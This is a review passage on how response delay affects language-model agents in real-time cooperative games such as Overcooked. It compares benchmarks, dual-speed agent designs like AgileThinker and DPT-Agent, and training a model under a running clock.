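Suppose a model writes 400 tokens before each action, at 100 tokens per second, so each decision takes 4 seconds. If the game runs at 5 ticks per second, that is 4 × 5 = 20 ticks, the full cooking time of a soup in Overcooked-AI. An episode of 400 ticks lasts 80 seconds and has room for at most 20 such decisions. One soup takes at least nine interactions, plus walking and turning, so an agent that chooses every primitive action would struggle to deliver even one. An agent that chooses options needs about nine decisions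 per soup, so working alone it could deliver two at most. To answer within a single tick, the model would have 0.2 seconds, or 20 tokens, which is enough to pick a letter from a menu but not to do much reasoning.

The formula assumes that the agent stands still while it waits, so it does not fit games in which the last command stays active.

Converted delays can also understate the real loss. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, tested a small neural network in a first-person shooting game. The network typically decided in about 2 milliseconds and a tick lasted 28.6 milliseconds, so their version of the conversion predicted almost no loss. When the game ran live, the network's hit accuracy was 14.8 percentage points lower on the same games. The conversion leaves out irregular delays on the computer running the game.

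Language models have irregular delays too. In *The World Won't Wait*, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a model built for speed, had a median response time of 0.88 seconds in a Mario game, but one response in twenty took more than 13 seconds. A conversion that used only the median would leave out those long delays.

### Rescue agents with and without the delay

*Reflex First, Reflect Later* applied its formula to simulated rescues, in which an agent collects valuable objects threatened by fire, flood or wind. The score is the share of the total value saved, with damaged objects counting for half their value. The simulator runs at 30 ticks per second. The table shows averages over the three hazards.

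| Agent | Seconds per decision | Score with the game frozen | Score with the delay | Actions per episode with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.94 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.83 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 5 |

GPT-3.5 was the weakest of these four language models when the game was frozen during decisions, but the best with the delay, because it could act more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 295 ticks per decision in fire and flood episodes that lasted at most 1,500 ticks, and it scored below the hand-written rules. The table shows how delay affects a ranking, but it doesn't show how today's models rank, because none of these models is current and GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

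The same work presents an agent called RRARA that acts before the language model has finished thinking. In its stronger version, a language model writes an ordered list of objects to rescue. Ordinary code starts on the first object at once, while a second call to a language model compares the current action with the newest observation and either approves it or names another object. The agent also calculates how much has changed since it made the list:

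staleness = λ_T·S_T + λ_A·S_A + λ_O·S_O + λ_H·S_H

The four S terms measure the time that has passed, the agent's own movement, changes to the objects and changes to the hazard. The λ terms are their weights. If the total reaches 0.6, the agent discards the list and asks for a new one.

RRARA scored 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the best ordinary language-model agent. The stored list accounts for most of this lead, since RRARA still scored 0.40 without the second model that checks the list. Training also helped, because RRARA used a GPT-3.5 trained on 1,000 examples from GPT-5. The same kind of training raised the ordinary GPT-3.5 agent from 0.25 to 0.35, which reduces RRARA's lead to 0.09. The rescues also involve no partner, and a partner's movements could make a stored plan out of date much sooner.

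### Difficulty and time pressure in Real-Time Reasoning Gym

An agent can do badly in a live game because the task is hard or because it has too little time. Wen and colleagues separate these causes in Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games with one setting for difficulty and another for time pressure.

In Freeway, the player crosses several lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, the apples disappear after a while, and hitting an obstacle is fatal. In Overcooked, the agent works for 100 ticks with a scripted partner that takes onions to a pot or a counter at random. A full soup earns 28 points: 3 for picking up a dish, 5 for collecting the soup and 20 for serving it. A score of 1 corresponds to 56 points, or two full soups, the most that any agent earned.

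A longer kitchen counter, more obstacles in Snake or a longer crossing in Freeway makes the game harder. Time pressure increases as the number of tokens a model can produce per tick falls from 32,000 to 4,000. Each agent ran 32 times in each setting.

The quick agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning, and chooses one action per tick. The deliberating agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, over several ticks if necessary, then writes a sequence of actions. The table shows their scores in the medium-difficulty kitchen, along with those of AgileThinker, which combines the two.

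| Tokens per tick | Quick agent | Deliberating agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 16,000 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

Time pressure did not affect the quick agent, because its answers always fitted within a tick. The deliberating agent scored highest of all at 16,000 tokens per tick but almost nothing at 8,000. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the agent carrying out plans based on old observations. In one Snake game, the agent did not account for the snake's movement while it was reasoning, and its plan steered the snake into a wall.

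By contrast, the quick agent's Overcooked score at 8,000 tokens per tick fell as difficulty rose, from 0.92 in the easy kitchen to 0.37 in the medium one and 0.09 in the hard one.

Cutting the long reasoning short did not combine the strengths of the two agents. R1 scored 0.66 in the medium kitchen when it was stopped after 8,000 tokens. It scored zero when it was stopped after 4,000, because the interrupted reasoning usually ended without a usable action. R1 also wrote programs that could act at every tick, and these scored between 0.37 and 0.58, depending on the time pressure. One of them stood idle with an onion when every pot was in use, instead of putting the onion down and fetching a plate.

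Even the tightest of these settings is slow for a video game. The researchers measured about 0.047 seconds per token on DeepSeek's own service, so a tick lasts roughly six minutes at 8,000 tokens and about three at 4,000. When they replaced the token count with a real clock at six minutes per tick, the agents ranked in the same order in Overcooked, with AgileThinker scoring 0.89, the quick agent 0.57 and the deliberating agent 0.00. In the illustrative kitchen, which runs at 5 ticks per second, a model producing 100 tokens per second would have 20 tokens per tick, 200 times fewer than in the tightest setting.

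### AgileThinker

AgileThinker runs R1 and V3 in parallel. R1 reasons continuously about the situation it last received. Towards the end of each tick, V3 reads the newest situation and R1's reasoning so far, even if unfinished, and chooses one action.

Suppose R1 starts planning at tick 10, when the left pot still needs an onion. Its plan is for the cook to add the onion and then fetch a dish. At tick 12, the partner fills the pot. The new description given to V3 includes this change, so V3 can skip to the plan's second step and fetch the dish. The deliberating agent would carry out the whole plan and take its onion to a full pot.

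V3 needed enough of each tick to make good use of R1's reasoning, and 500 tokens was too few. Reserving too many tokens meant V3 had to start earlier and saw less of that reasoning. About 2,000 tokens worked best in Overcooked and Snake, and about 5,000 in Freeway.

At 4,000 tokens per tick, AgileThinker averaged 0.58 across the three games, the quick agent 0.39 and the deliberating agent 0.05. At 32,000 tokens per tick, AgileThinker had no advantage over the deliberating agent, scoring 0.90 to its 0.92.

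Running two models at once uses more computing power, so Wen and colleagues also tested a version in which the models took turns within the same token budget. At 8,000 tokens per tick, this version still scored 0.85 in Overcooked. Both models were frozen, so most of the improvement came from how the scaffold combined them. At this slow pace, therefore, the deliberating agent acted late largely because of its scaffold.

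The evidence comes almost entirely from DeepSeek models because V3 has to read R1's reasoning as R1 writes it, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not provide their models' full reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers could pass on only finished plans, and they tested this only in Freeway. At 4,000 tokens per tick, the combined agent scored 0.26 there, compared with 0.12 for the quick agent and 0.05 for the deliberating one.

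A better quick model can also remove AgileThinker's advantage. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 in the hard kitchen at 4,000 tokens per tick, AgileThinker scored 0.45 and the quick agent 0.52. In Freeway the two were nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.47. The claim that AgileThinker "consistently" does better therefore doesn't hold in the tightest settings. The scripted kitchen partner also never reacts to the agent, so these games don't test whether acting late confuses a partner who is trying to adapt. Other researchers have built two-speed agents for cooking with people.

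### Why most coordination scores leave out latency

The earlier sections' scores for language-model agents in Overcooked-AI, Clean Up and Commons Harvest all come from stepped play, in which the game waits for the agents to act. Some studies also report decision times, but these do not affect the scores. For example, the 6.80 deliveries by Mao and Perrault's trained agents measure how well the agents chose actions over 400 ticks, but not whether they could have kept up if the game had not waited.

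Stepped play is partly inherited from reinforcement learning. Researchers wrote these games as programs that take everyone's actions and return the next state, which lets training run through millions of ticks as fast as the computer allows. Waiting for the model also makes results easier to reproduce, because a busy server or a slow connection cannot change a score. Stepped play is common outside coordination games too. Of eight earlier game benchmarks listed in *The World Won't Wait*, five wait for the model and three keep running.

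A timer inside the game does not make the game run in real time. In stepped Overcooked-AI, a soup's cooking time passes only when the agents act, so the timer tests whether an agent can plan around a delay, not whether it can decide quickly.

### How far faster inference would help

In the illustrative kitchen, which runs at 5 ticks per second, a model would have to generate 2,000 tokens per second to produce 400 tokens within one tick. AgileThinker's quick process, which uses 2,000 tokens, would need 10,000 tokens per second. Models that write no reasoning come much closer to deciding within a tick. Jev, which picks from a list of choices, takes about half a second per decision, which would still take up three ticks.

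Freezing a game during each decision shows how much a model would gain from deciding instantly. In *The World Won't Wait*, this raised GPT-6.1-sol's average from 1.5 to 43.9, on a scale where 100 is a target set for each game. Jev's average rose from 13.5 to 28.3. Delay therefore deprived GPT-6.1-sol, the slower model, of nearly all of its score, but even without delay both models averaged less than half the target.

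*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the speed more gradually. It tested models on 50 web and game tasks, such as bidding in an auction or steering a snake, and advanced the clock according to the number of tokens each model produced. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at low reasoning effort. Each task counts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little.

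| Model | 32 tokens per second | 64 tokens per second | 128 tokens per second | Clock stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 44 | 56 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 54 | 58 | 60 |
| Kimi-K3 | 22 | 24 | 58 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 34 | 32 | 42 |

Faster generation helped Claude and Kimi a great deal but Gemini hardly at all. Even with the clock stopped, every model failed at least 38% of the tasks, which means that much of the difficulty had causes other than speed.

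Extra reasoning helps more when the clock is stopped. With the clock stopped, Claude Opus 5 solved 62% of tasks at low effort and 70% at high effort. At 64 tokens per second, the higher effort lowered its result from 44% to 30%, and on a real clock it solved only 14%. More reasoning can still help while the clock is running, as it did for Kimi-K3, which rose from 24% to 36% at 64 tokens per second.

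The fastest models did not do best when tasks ran in real time. GPT Realtime 2, which OpenAI designed for low delay, took 1.6 seconds per decision at low effort and solved 15% of tasks on average, while GPT-6 Astra took 3.3 seconds and solved 42%. In the game tasks, people solved 72% and the best agent solved 31.7%. People acted about every 0.9 seconds, while the agents took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

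Shin and colleagues separate the effect of late decisions from that of bad ones by comparing three players: a hand-written program that acts at once, the same program made to wait as long as the neural network does, and the network itself. The difference in performance between the two programs is the loss from lateness, and any further loss when the network replaces the delayed program comes from worse decisions.

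On one computer, lateness and worse decisions each lowered hit accuracy by about 6 to 9 percentage points. On another, which almost never skipped a tick, the loss from lateness disappeared, but worse decisions still lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, which faster inference would not have recovered. The network is not a language model, so these figures do not apply to one, but a similar comparison could be made by delaying a scripted cook by a language model's response times. This would show how much of that model's low score comes from lateness.

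### Where an old observation still misleads

Some decisions go out of date faster than others. "Step north" may be wrong one tick later if the partner has moved into that tile, while "fetch a dish" can remain sensible for many ticks. If the language model chooses only the task and ordinary code handles the movement, the code can find a route from the current positions, so a late decision does less harm than it would if the model chose each step.

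In *The World Won't Wait*, Jev scored about the same in a flying game whether the game paused while it responded (6.9) or kept running (7.1). The model chooses a schedule of wing flaps, which continues between responses. The researchers suggest that this may explain why delay did little harm, but they did not test this separately.

A new observation does not help if the model keeps relying on an old conclusion. In one of Tang and colleagues' web tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had to close bookings for cancelled cruises. It closed them correctly, but an update at 100 seconds reopened one. The model received the new screen at 106 seconds, waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving the cancelled cruise open for booking.

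A language model reviewed 2,326 failures on the real clock and attributed 9% to missed changes of this kind, 19% to thinking too long and 13% to acting or waiting at the wrong moment. These shares depend on that model's judgement, but they suggest that many agents manage time badly even when they have the information. Training may contribute. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that models usually learn to reason in environments that wait for them, where they don't need to track time.

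Even an instant answer can be out of date if observations are infrequent. Tang and colleagues send one screenshot per second, so an enemy can change direction between screenshots. A kitchen game running at 5 ticks per second would advance five ticks in that time.

The scaffold can catch some late actions before they do harm. When the model's answer arrives in the Tetris game of *The World Won't Wait*, the scaffold checks whether the falling piece can still reach the chosen place, and can query the model again if it can't. A scaffold for a cooking game could likewise check that a pot still has room for an onion. This would stop an impossible action but not a pointless one, such as fetching a second dish after the partner has brought one.

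## Reducing delay: a fast controller beside the model, and training under a clock

Checking a late answer before using it prevents some mistakes, but the character has still lost time waiting for it. Researchers have tried to reduce this delay in two ways. One is to let a faster controller play while the language model is still reasoning, as Wen and colleagues did with AgileThinker. The other is to train the model in a game that keeps running while the model reasons.

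### A large model, a small model and code

*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early cooking agent with fast and slow components. The Hierarchical Language Agent cooks with a person, who can make requests in ordinary language. Its models are long outdated, but later agents divide the work between components in similar ways.

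The kitchen is harder than the original Overcooked-AI. Players chop the ingredients, cook one of four soups and serve it before the order expires. A soup left in the pot too long catches fire. A game lasts 100 seconds, and the agent makes 2.5 moves per second, or 3.5 in the fastest kitchen. A delivery earns 15 or 20 points, and an expired order loses 5.

The agent has three parts that run at different speeds:

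- A large model, GPT-3.5, works out what the person wants, checks whether the agent has done it and writes chat messages.
- A small model, a compressed Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, picks the next of 21 options, such as "Chop Tomato".
- Ordinary code finds a route and makes the moves.

Suppose a person asks for three chopped tomatoes and later says "one more". The small model starts acting on those words immediately. Meanwhile, the large model infers from the earlier requests that "one" means a chopped tomato. This clearer request then replaces the original words in the small model's prompt.

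The small model's preference does not settle the choice alone. Code gives each option a score,

score(a) = log P(a) + α · V(a)

and picks the highest. P(a) is the probability the small model gives to option a, V(a) is a hand-written value for that option in the current kitchen, and α sets how much the hand-written value counts.

For example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to chopping a tomato, which has a value of 0.5, and 0.4 to plating a soup that is about to burn, which has a value of 1. If α is 0.5, chopping scores −0.26 and plating −0.42, so the agent chops. If α is 2, chopping scores 0.49 and plating 1.08, so it plates the soup. In the real agent, α is smaller while a person's request is outstanding, which gives the model more influence, and larger once the agent has fulfilled the request, which gives the hand-written values more influence.

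### Latency and scores with human partners

Liu and colleagues compared the full agent with one without the small model and one without the large model. All three kept the code that moves the character. Sixty volunteers took part, 15 in each of four kitchens, and each played one scored round with every agent.

| Agent | Seconds to choose an option | Ring | Partition | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
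| Large model and code | 4.16 | 80.9 | 33.0 | 102.4 | 60.8 |
| Small model and code | 2.30 | 92.5 | 57.7 | 103.8 | 71.2 |
| Full agent | 1.07 | 114.4 | 100.3 | 130.3 | 117.2 |

At 2.5 moves per second, a delay of 4.16 seconds lasts about ten moves, and a delay of 1.07 seconds lasts about three. The slowest agent often acted on orders that were no longer open. Only 27% of its deliveries matched an open order, compared with 85% for the small-model agent and 100% for the full agent. Fires broke out in 11.8% of the slowest agent's rounds and 2.9% of the full agent's.

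The agent with only the small model was slower than the full agent because it had to write a chat message and choose an option in the same answer. Much of the full agent's speed therefore came from separating conversation from action.

Liu and colleagues also report a latency of 0.08 seconds per primitive action. They describe this as an order of magnitude better than the next-best agent's 0.28 seconds, but it is only 3.5 times faster. The 0.08 seconds is an average they calculated by dividing the time taken to choose an option by the number of moves in it. The agent still waits about a second for each new option, and the code then makes the moves almost without delay.

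They also removed the code and let the small model choose primitive actions, with the positions of all items in its prompt. In a test with a partner who only chopped ingredients, this agent kept moving left into the tomato tile and scored −20, the lowest possible result. It took 0.71 seconds per move, but making the same choice faster would still have left it stuck.

The hand-written values helped the full agent more than the other two agents, so its lead is not due to speed alone. The agent with only the large model did not use the values, and the agent with only the small model kept α at its lower setting throughout.

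Tests with substitute models showed that the large model's main contribution was understanding the person. When Liu and colleagues replaced the large model, GPT-3.5, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, latency barely changed, but success fell from 90% to 40% with hinted requests and from 70% to 40% with ambiguous ones. Routine cooking evidently did not need a stronger small model. In the chopping test, when the partner made no requests, a 7-billion-parameter small model scored 64, compared with 55 for the usual 13-billion-parameter model.

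### DPT-Agent: code that keeps cooking

The Hierarchical Language Agent still has to wait for a language model at every new option. DPT-Agent, introduced by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, removes this wait. Its fast controller is a finite-state machine, ordinary code that switches between set behaviours according to the state of the kitchen. By default it works on the burger order with the least time left, and a path planner makes the moves.

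The language model changes this routine by writing short conditional tasks, such as "prepare beef if fewer than three pieces are cooking or ready". The state machine carries these out first and then returns to its default work. If the model is still generating its output, or adds no task, the agent keeps cooking.

Two other calls to the model run in the background. One reviews recent play and writes guidelines for the agent. The other, the theory-of-mind module, describes the partner's habits. At tick 78 of one game, it detected that the partner kept preparing beef and suggested that the agent handle the lettuce, bread and assembly.

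Each tick lasts 0.25 seconds. A burger earns 15 to 25 points, and a missed order or wrong burger loses 10. Zhang and colleagues compared DPT-Agent with two common prompting methods: ReAct, in which a model reasons before acting, and Reflexion, in which it also reviews its mistakes. The first column shows the average score of 17 models playing with scripted partners. The other two columns show scores from games with 68 students, in which every agent used GPT-4o-mini.

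| Agent | Scripted partners | People, New Counter Circuit | People, New Asymmetric Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 11.8 | 99.0 | 115.0 |
| Reflexion | 15.5 | 97.8 | 119.7 |
| DPT-Agent without theory of mind | 44.2 | 103.2 | 152.0 |
| DPT-Agent | 46.6 | 111.5 | 160.6 |

With scripted partners, DPT-Agent's model took 10.1 seconds per output on average, only slightly less than ReAct's 10.9 and Reflexion's 11.8. Unlike them, DPT-Agent could do useful work while waiting for the model. With DeepSeek-R1, each output took about 35 seconds, or 139 ticks, yet this version scored 74.3, the highest of all.

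But the comparison with scripted partners probably exaggerates the value of the reasoning. The prompts for ReAct and Reflexion told the model to supply enough tasks to keep the agent busy, while DPT-Agent had its default routine. For the games with people, the researchers gave ReAct and Reflexion a state machine too. DPT-Agent then scored 13% higher than the best of them in one kitchen and 34% higher in the other, whereas its score had been three times as high with scripted partners. The change from scripted to human partners may also have affected the gap.

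The theory-of-mind module added 8 or 9 points, roughly one standard error, when the agent played with people. With scripted partners, it raised the score for 10 of the 17 models and lowered it for the other 7. In New Asymmetric Advantages, the students ranked the version without the module higher, both for cooperation and as a preferred partner.

The state machine could also play well without a language model, scoring 65 when it worked alone in a kitchen. When Zhang and colleagues added a language model but left out the theory-of-mind module, scores ranged from −10 to 60 across 15 models, so the models' instructions did not improve on the default routine in solo play.

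A model might be more useful with a partner, since a fixed routine cannot adjust when the partner is already preparing the beef. But the published comparisons do not include a test in which the state machine plays with a partner and the language model is removed. They show that DPT-Agent makes better use of a slow model than ReAct or Reflexion does, but not how much the model adds to the code.

### Other ways to connect a slow model to a fast one

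Later designs differ in what the slow model supplies. In *DPMT* (2025), a large model reasons about a human partner's intentions while a smaller one chooses options. *The Latent Bridge* (2026) converts the slow model's internal activity into a few extra inputs for the fast model, without using text. The fast model acts about 15 times per second, while the slow model deliberates about once per second.

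The slow model can also do all its work between games. In *The World Won't Wait*, GPT-6.1-sol studies games that the faster model Jev has played badly. It tries other moves from saved positions with the game paused, then writes short rules, such as "release the jump button before jumping again" in Mario. Jev tests draft rules in running games, and a new set replaces the old one only if it scores higher on separate validation tasks. Jev plays the scored games without GPT-6.1-sol.

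Two rounds raised Jev's average from 13.5 to 24.2 out of 100 without changing its weights. Practice was essential to this gain, since after one round, rules tested by both models raised the score to 19.4, while rules written only from records of failed games left it at 13.1. The method needs a game that researchers can save and restart, and the rules cannot respond to new events during play. That could matter with an unfamiliar partner, which none of the six types of game includes.

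### Training a model while the clock runs

A second controller compensates for a model that reasons too long. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* instead trains the model, Qwen3-4B, to decide how long to reason. The training uses eight rollouts per group and a form of the group-based reinforcement learning that Mao and Perrault used.

As in the games of Wen and colleagues, the model has a set allowance of tokens per tick. Training has three parts.

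**Real-time play.** The model practises in a game that keeps moving, so a long answer can cost it reward.

**New observations during reasoning.** The software adds each new game state to the text while the model is still reasoning, instead of waiting until the model has acted, as is usual. If a car has moved into the next lane, the model can change its plan before stepping out.

**A gradually faster clock.** Training starts with 1,600 tokens per tick and lowers the allowance every 40 steps, over 640 steps in total. At training step n, the allowance is

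Δₙ = 1600 · ρ^⌊n/40⌋, where ρ = (Δ_target / 1600)^(40/640)

For a target of 50 tokens, ρ is about 0.805, so each change cuts the allowance by nearly a fifth. The model has about 1,288 tokens per tick after the first change, 283 halfway through training and 62 in the last 40 steps.

The researchers trained and tested the model in Snake and Frogger, a game where a frog crosses lanes of traffic. Each game had three training tasks and one task that the model saw only in testing. In the unseen Frogger task, the frog has to cross the road and return to its starting tile. In the unseen Snake task, the snake has to eat numbered food in order.

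For Snake, the researchers added the three parts one at a time. The table gives the average reward (maximum 1) at 200, 100 and 50 tokens per tick.

| Training | Trained tasks: 200 | 100 | 50 | Unseen task: 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped play | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Real-time play | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
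| + gradually faster clock | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Real-time play made the largest difference at 50 tokens per tick, where it raised the reward on trained tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. New observations helped most at 200 tokens. The gradual clock helped most at the faster speeds on trained tasks, but added only 0.03 to the reward on the unseen task at 50 tokens. Because each row adds a part to the one above, the table does not show how much each part would help by itself. The gradual clock, for instance, might help less without the new observations.

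### What agents lose when the clock speeds up

Across both games, the agent trained in stepped play lost at least 97% of its reward on all tasks when the allowance fell from 400 tokens per tick to 50. The agent with the full training lost 18% on trained tasks and 31% on unseen ones.

Two other agents fell in between. One trained in real time but had to stop reasoning and act within each tick, and it lost 43% on trained tasks and 54% on unseen ones. The other, a version of AgileThinker built from the stepped-play agent, lost 60% on trained tasks and 52% on unseen ones.

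On the unseen Frogger task at 50 tokens per tick, the agents failed through real-time errors and logic errors. In a real-time error, the agent lost because the game changed while it was not acting, such as when a car hit the frog while the agent was still reasoning. A logic error is a losing move, such as stepping in front of a car.

| Agent | Real-time errors (%) | Logic errors (%) | Wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
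| Trained in stepped play | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Had to act every tick | 0.0 | 75.8 | 24.2 |
| Full training | 19.0 | 11.7 | 69.3 |

A strict time limit eliminated late actions, but the model took bad ones instead. The full training reduced both late and bad actions by letting the model reason for several ticks when waiting was safe and answer quickly when it was not. The stepped-play agent made no logic errors at this speed, but that is weak evidence about its judgement because the game always ended while it was still reasoning. At 400 tokens per tick, it won 49.2% of episodes and still made no logic errors.

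An agent trained to act without any reasoning was unaffected by the clock, but it scored lower on average. The full method beat it by an average of 33% on trained tasks, so even a short piece of reasoning was worth the delay in these games.

### What the result implies about latency

The stepped-play agent and the fully trained one started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and had the same number of tokens per tick, so most of the difference at high speed comes from training rather than from an unavoidable delay in producing text. A frozen model that reasons for too long may have learned to do so in games and tasks that always paused until it responded.

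This makes it harder to say whether the method or the scaffold causes late actions. Part of the remedy is a change to the scaffold, which has to add new observations while the model is reasoning. But the researchers tested that change only together with real-time training, so it is unclear how much it would help a frozen model. Wen and colleagues showed that a two-speed scaffold can help larger frozen models at slower speeds, but the same kind of scaffold helped the small model in Frogger and Snake much less than training did.

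Generation speed is still a limit. In DPT-Agent's kitchen, which runs at four ticks per second, a model would need to generate 200 tokens per second to get even the smallest token allowance in the training experiment. The experiment also covers only one small model in two simple games, and the gradual clock requires control over the speed of the training environment.

### What a partner would add

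Frogger and Snake each have one player. In Frogger, the cars move along their lanes whatever the frog does, so a model can learn to predict where they will be when it finishes reasoning. A partner in a cooking game is harder to predict, because the partner may change plans in response to the agent. An agent that acts late can also get in the partner's way, a problem that single-player games don't have.

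*CoWork-X* (2026) puts two copies of the same agent in a kitchen based on DPT-Agent's and names three demands of playing together. The agents have to infer each other's intentions from their actions, respond within a fraction of a second, and divide the work without fixed roles. Training under a clock directly addresses only the demand for fast responses, so two agents with no delay could still both go to fetch the same onion.

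Training both cooks together could help with all three, but they might learn to rely on each other's habits, including how long the other usually pauses. A slower or faster partner could then disrupt them. To test this, researchers could train Qwen3-4B under a clock in a kitchen, first with a partner that follows a fixed routine and then with one that reacts. Changing only the partner's response time after training would show whether the agent had learned to coordinate or only learned its partner's timing.

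## Cooking timers, handovers and acting in the same tick

Agents in stepped games have all the time they need to decide, so decision latency cannot explain why they sometimes act at the wrong moment. An agent might stand beside a cooking pot when it could be chopping, reach a partner's unfinished task after the deadline, or act one tick before its teammates.

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, order joint tasks by the gap between two agents' actions. If one agent acts at tick t and the other at tick t′, the gap is

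Δt = |t − t′|

| Demand | Gap allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Long dependence | No fixed limit | One agent gathers wood for a pickaxe, which lets another mine stone much later |
| Handover | A few ticks | One agent starts mining a rock and another must finish |
| Synchronous action | None | Several agents strike the same rock in the same tick |

Tessera and colleagues count Overcooked-AI among the games with short handovers. This is debatable, because an onion on a counter stays there until a cook takes it, so the second cook has no deadline except the end of the episode. Coop Mining is a clearer example because it has a limit of three ticks.

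A cooking timer sets a minimum wait rather than a maximum. Even a cook working alone has to find something useful to do during that time.

### Planning around a timer

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ParaCook*, describe a timer as a delay d(u, v) between two steps of a recipe, u and v:

start of v ≥ end of u + d(u, v)

In their kitchen, chopping takes 4 units of time and frying takes 24. A burger with lettuce needs chopped, fried meat and chopped lettuce. Ignoring walking time, a cook making two burgers one step at a time needs 2 × (4 + 24 + 4) = 64 units. A faster plan is to chop the first portion of meat and start frying it, then chop the second and fry it in another pan, and chop all the lettuce while the meat fries. The second portion starts frying at 8 and finishes at 32, so the two burgers take half as long.

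Early results suggested that language models were bad at planning around cooking delays. In *Robotouille* (2025), a cooking simulation for one agent, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed 47% of tasks without cooking delays and only 11% with them. GPT-4o is long outdated, and the two sets of tasks used different recipes, so the delays may not account for the whole difference.

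Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate scheduling by making movement easier. The model names a tile, code finds the route, and agents can pass through each other. One model writes a complete plan for up to three agents before any of them moves. Across 360 tasks, the success rates for five models, none of them current, were 65.0% for GPT-5, 47.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 2.2% for Qwen3-Max.

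Poor scheduling explains little of this. When Zhang and colleagues removed the kitchen and gave the models only a list of steps, durations and dependencies, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always produced valid schedules, only about 2% longer than the shortest possible. Claude Opus 4.1 had failed most of the kitchen tasks, but its schedules were also always valid and less than 10% longer than the shortest possible.

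Most errors in the kitchen were of three kinds. Plans had an agent move onto a tile occupied by a workstation, use a workstation from too far away, or pick something up with its hands full. The model no longer had to find a route, but it still had to choose the right tile to stand on and keep track of what each agent was holding. A menu that listed only possible actions, like Mao and Perrault's, would prevent all three.

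The successful plans also lost more time to walking than to waiting. On hard tasks, successful runs averaged 88.1 units for GPT-5 and 73.6 for human players. Walking accounts for 13.7 units of the 14.6-unit difference, and GPT-5 spent slightly less time waiting than people did. On medium tasks, GPT-5 waited longer than people did, 10.3 units against 7.4, but it still lost more time to walking.

Writing the whole plan in advance hurt some models. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 95.8% of easy tasks when it planned a few actions at a time and saw the results before continuing, compared with 55.0% when it reasoned in writing but planned everything at once. Its success on hard tasks rose from zero to 25%. The requirement to plan everything at once therefore caused many of Claude's failures. The other models did not benefit consistently from feedback, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on hard tasks fell from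 37.5% to 20.8%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the runs with feedback used a smaller set of tasks.

### Asking for help and giving it

In ParaCook, one model planned for every cook, so no agent had to ask another for anything. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires agents to make requests. Two agents work on opposite sides of a counter. One has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender, while the other has the pot, oven and delivery point. Only one agent knows the recipe. To cook an apple, the agent with the oven has to ask its partner to pick one up and put it on the counter.

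Items can stay on the counter indefinitely, but the pair must finish within 1.5 times the shortest possible number of ticks. The 30 tasks have six levels of difficulty, set by the number of joint actions they need. GPT-4o, the best of ten now-outdated models, succeeded in 94% of runs at the first level, 34% at the fourth and 4% at the sixth. Ten human participants performed almost perfectly at every level.

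To find out which side of the exchange failed, Sun and colleagues scored each request and each response. They compare an agent's actions with a correct sequence:

progress = (1 + β²) · D / (m + β² · n)

Here m is the number of actions in the correct sequence, n is the number the agent has taken, D is how many of those match the sequence in order, and β is 0.95. Suppose the correct sequence has four actions, and the agent has taken five, three of which match. The agent's progress is then 0.67. If its partner asks for the missing fourth action, taking that action would raise progress to 0.81, so the request counts as correct. If the partner asks for a useless action instead, taking it would lower progress to 0.61, so the request counts as wrong.

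Most models with at least 14 billion parameters did better at responding to requests than at making them. This makes sense because responding mostly means following an instruction, while making a request requires an agent to notice what it cannot do alone and work out what should happen next. However, the two scores are linked, because an agent that faithfully carries out a wrong request also gets a low score for its response.

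Sun and colleagues then tested four of the models on five joint actions from the same recipe, one at a time. The models did well on the first action and worse on later ones. Rewriting the recipe so that each step was a single action improved the scores, but the decline remained. It largely disappeared when the researchers moved the tested action to the start of the recipe. The models could therefore request and perform these actions, but had trouble finding the right step in the middle of a list. A scaffold that crosses off completed steps might fix this, but the researchers did not test one in this experiment.

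A pair can also succeed while working together badly. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) examined teams from three model families in Collab-Overcooked. Teams with high success rates often repeated work, answered requests late or not at all, and relied on the game's checker to correct invalid actions. Results depended strongly on which model took which role. Prompting the agents to reason about their partner's beliefs and intentions improved some measures but did not reliably remove the problems.

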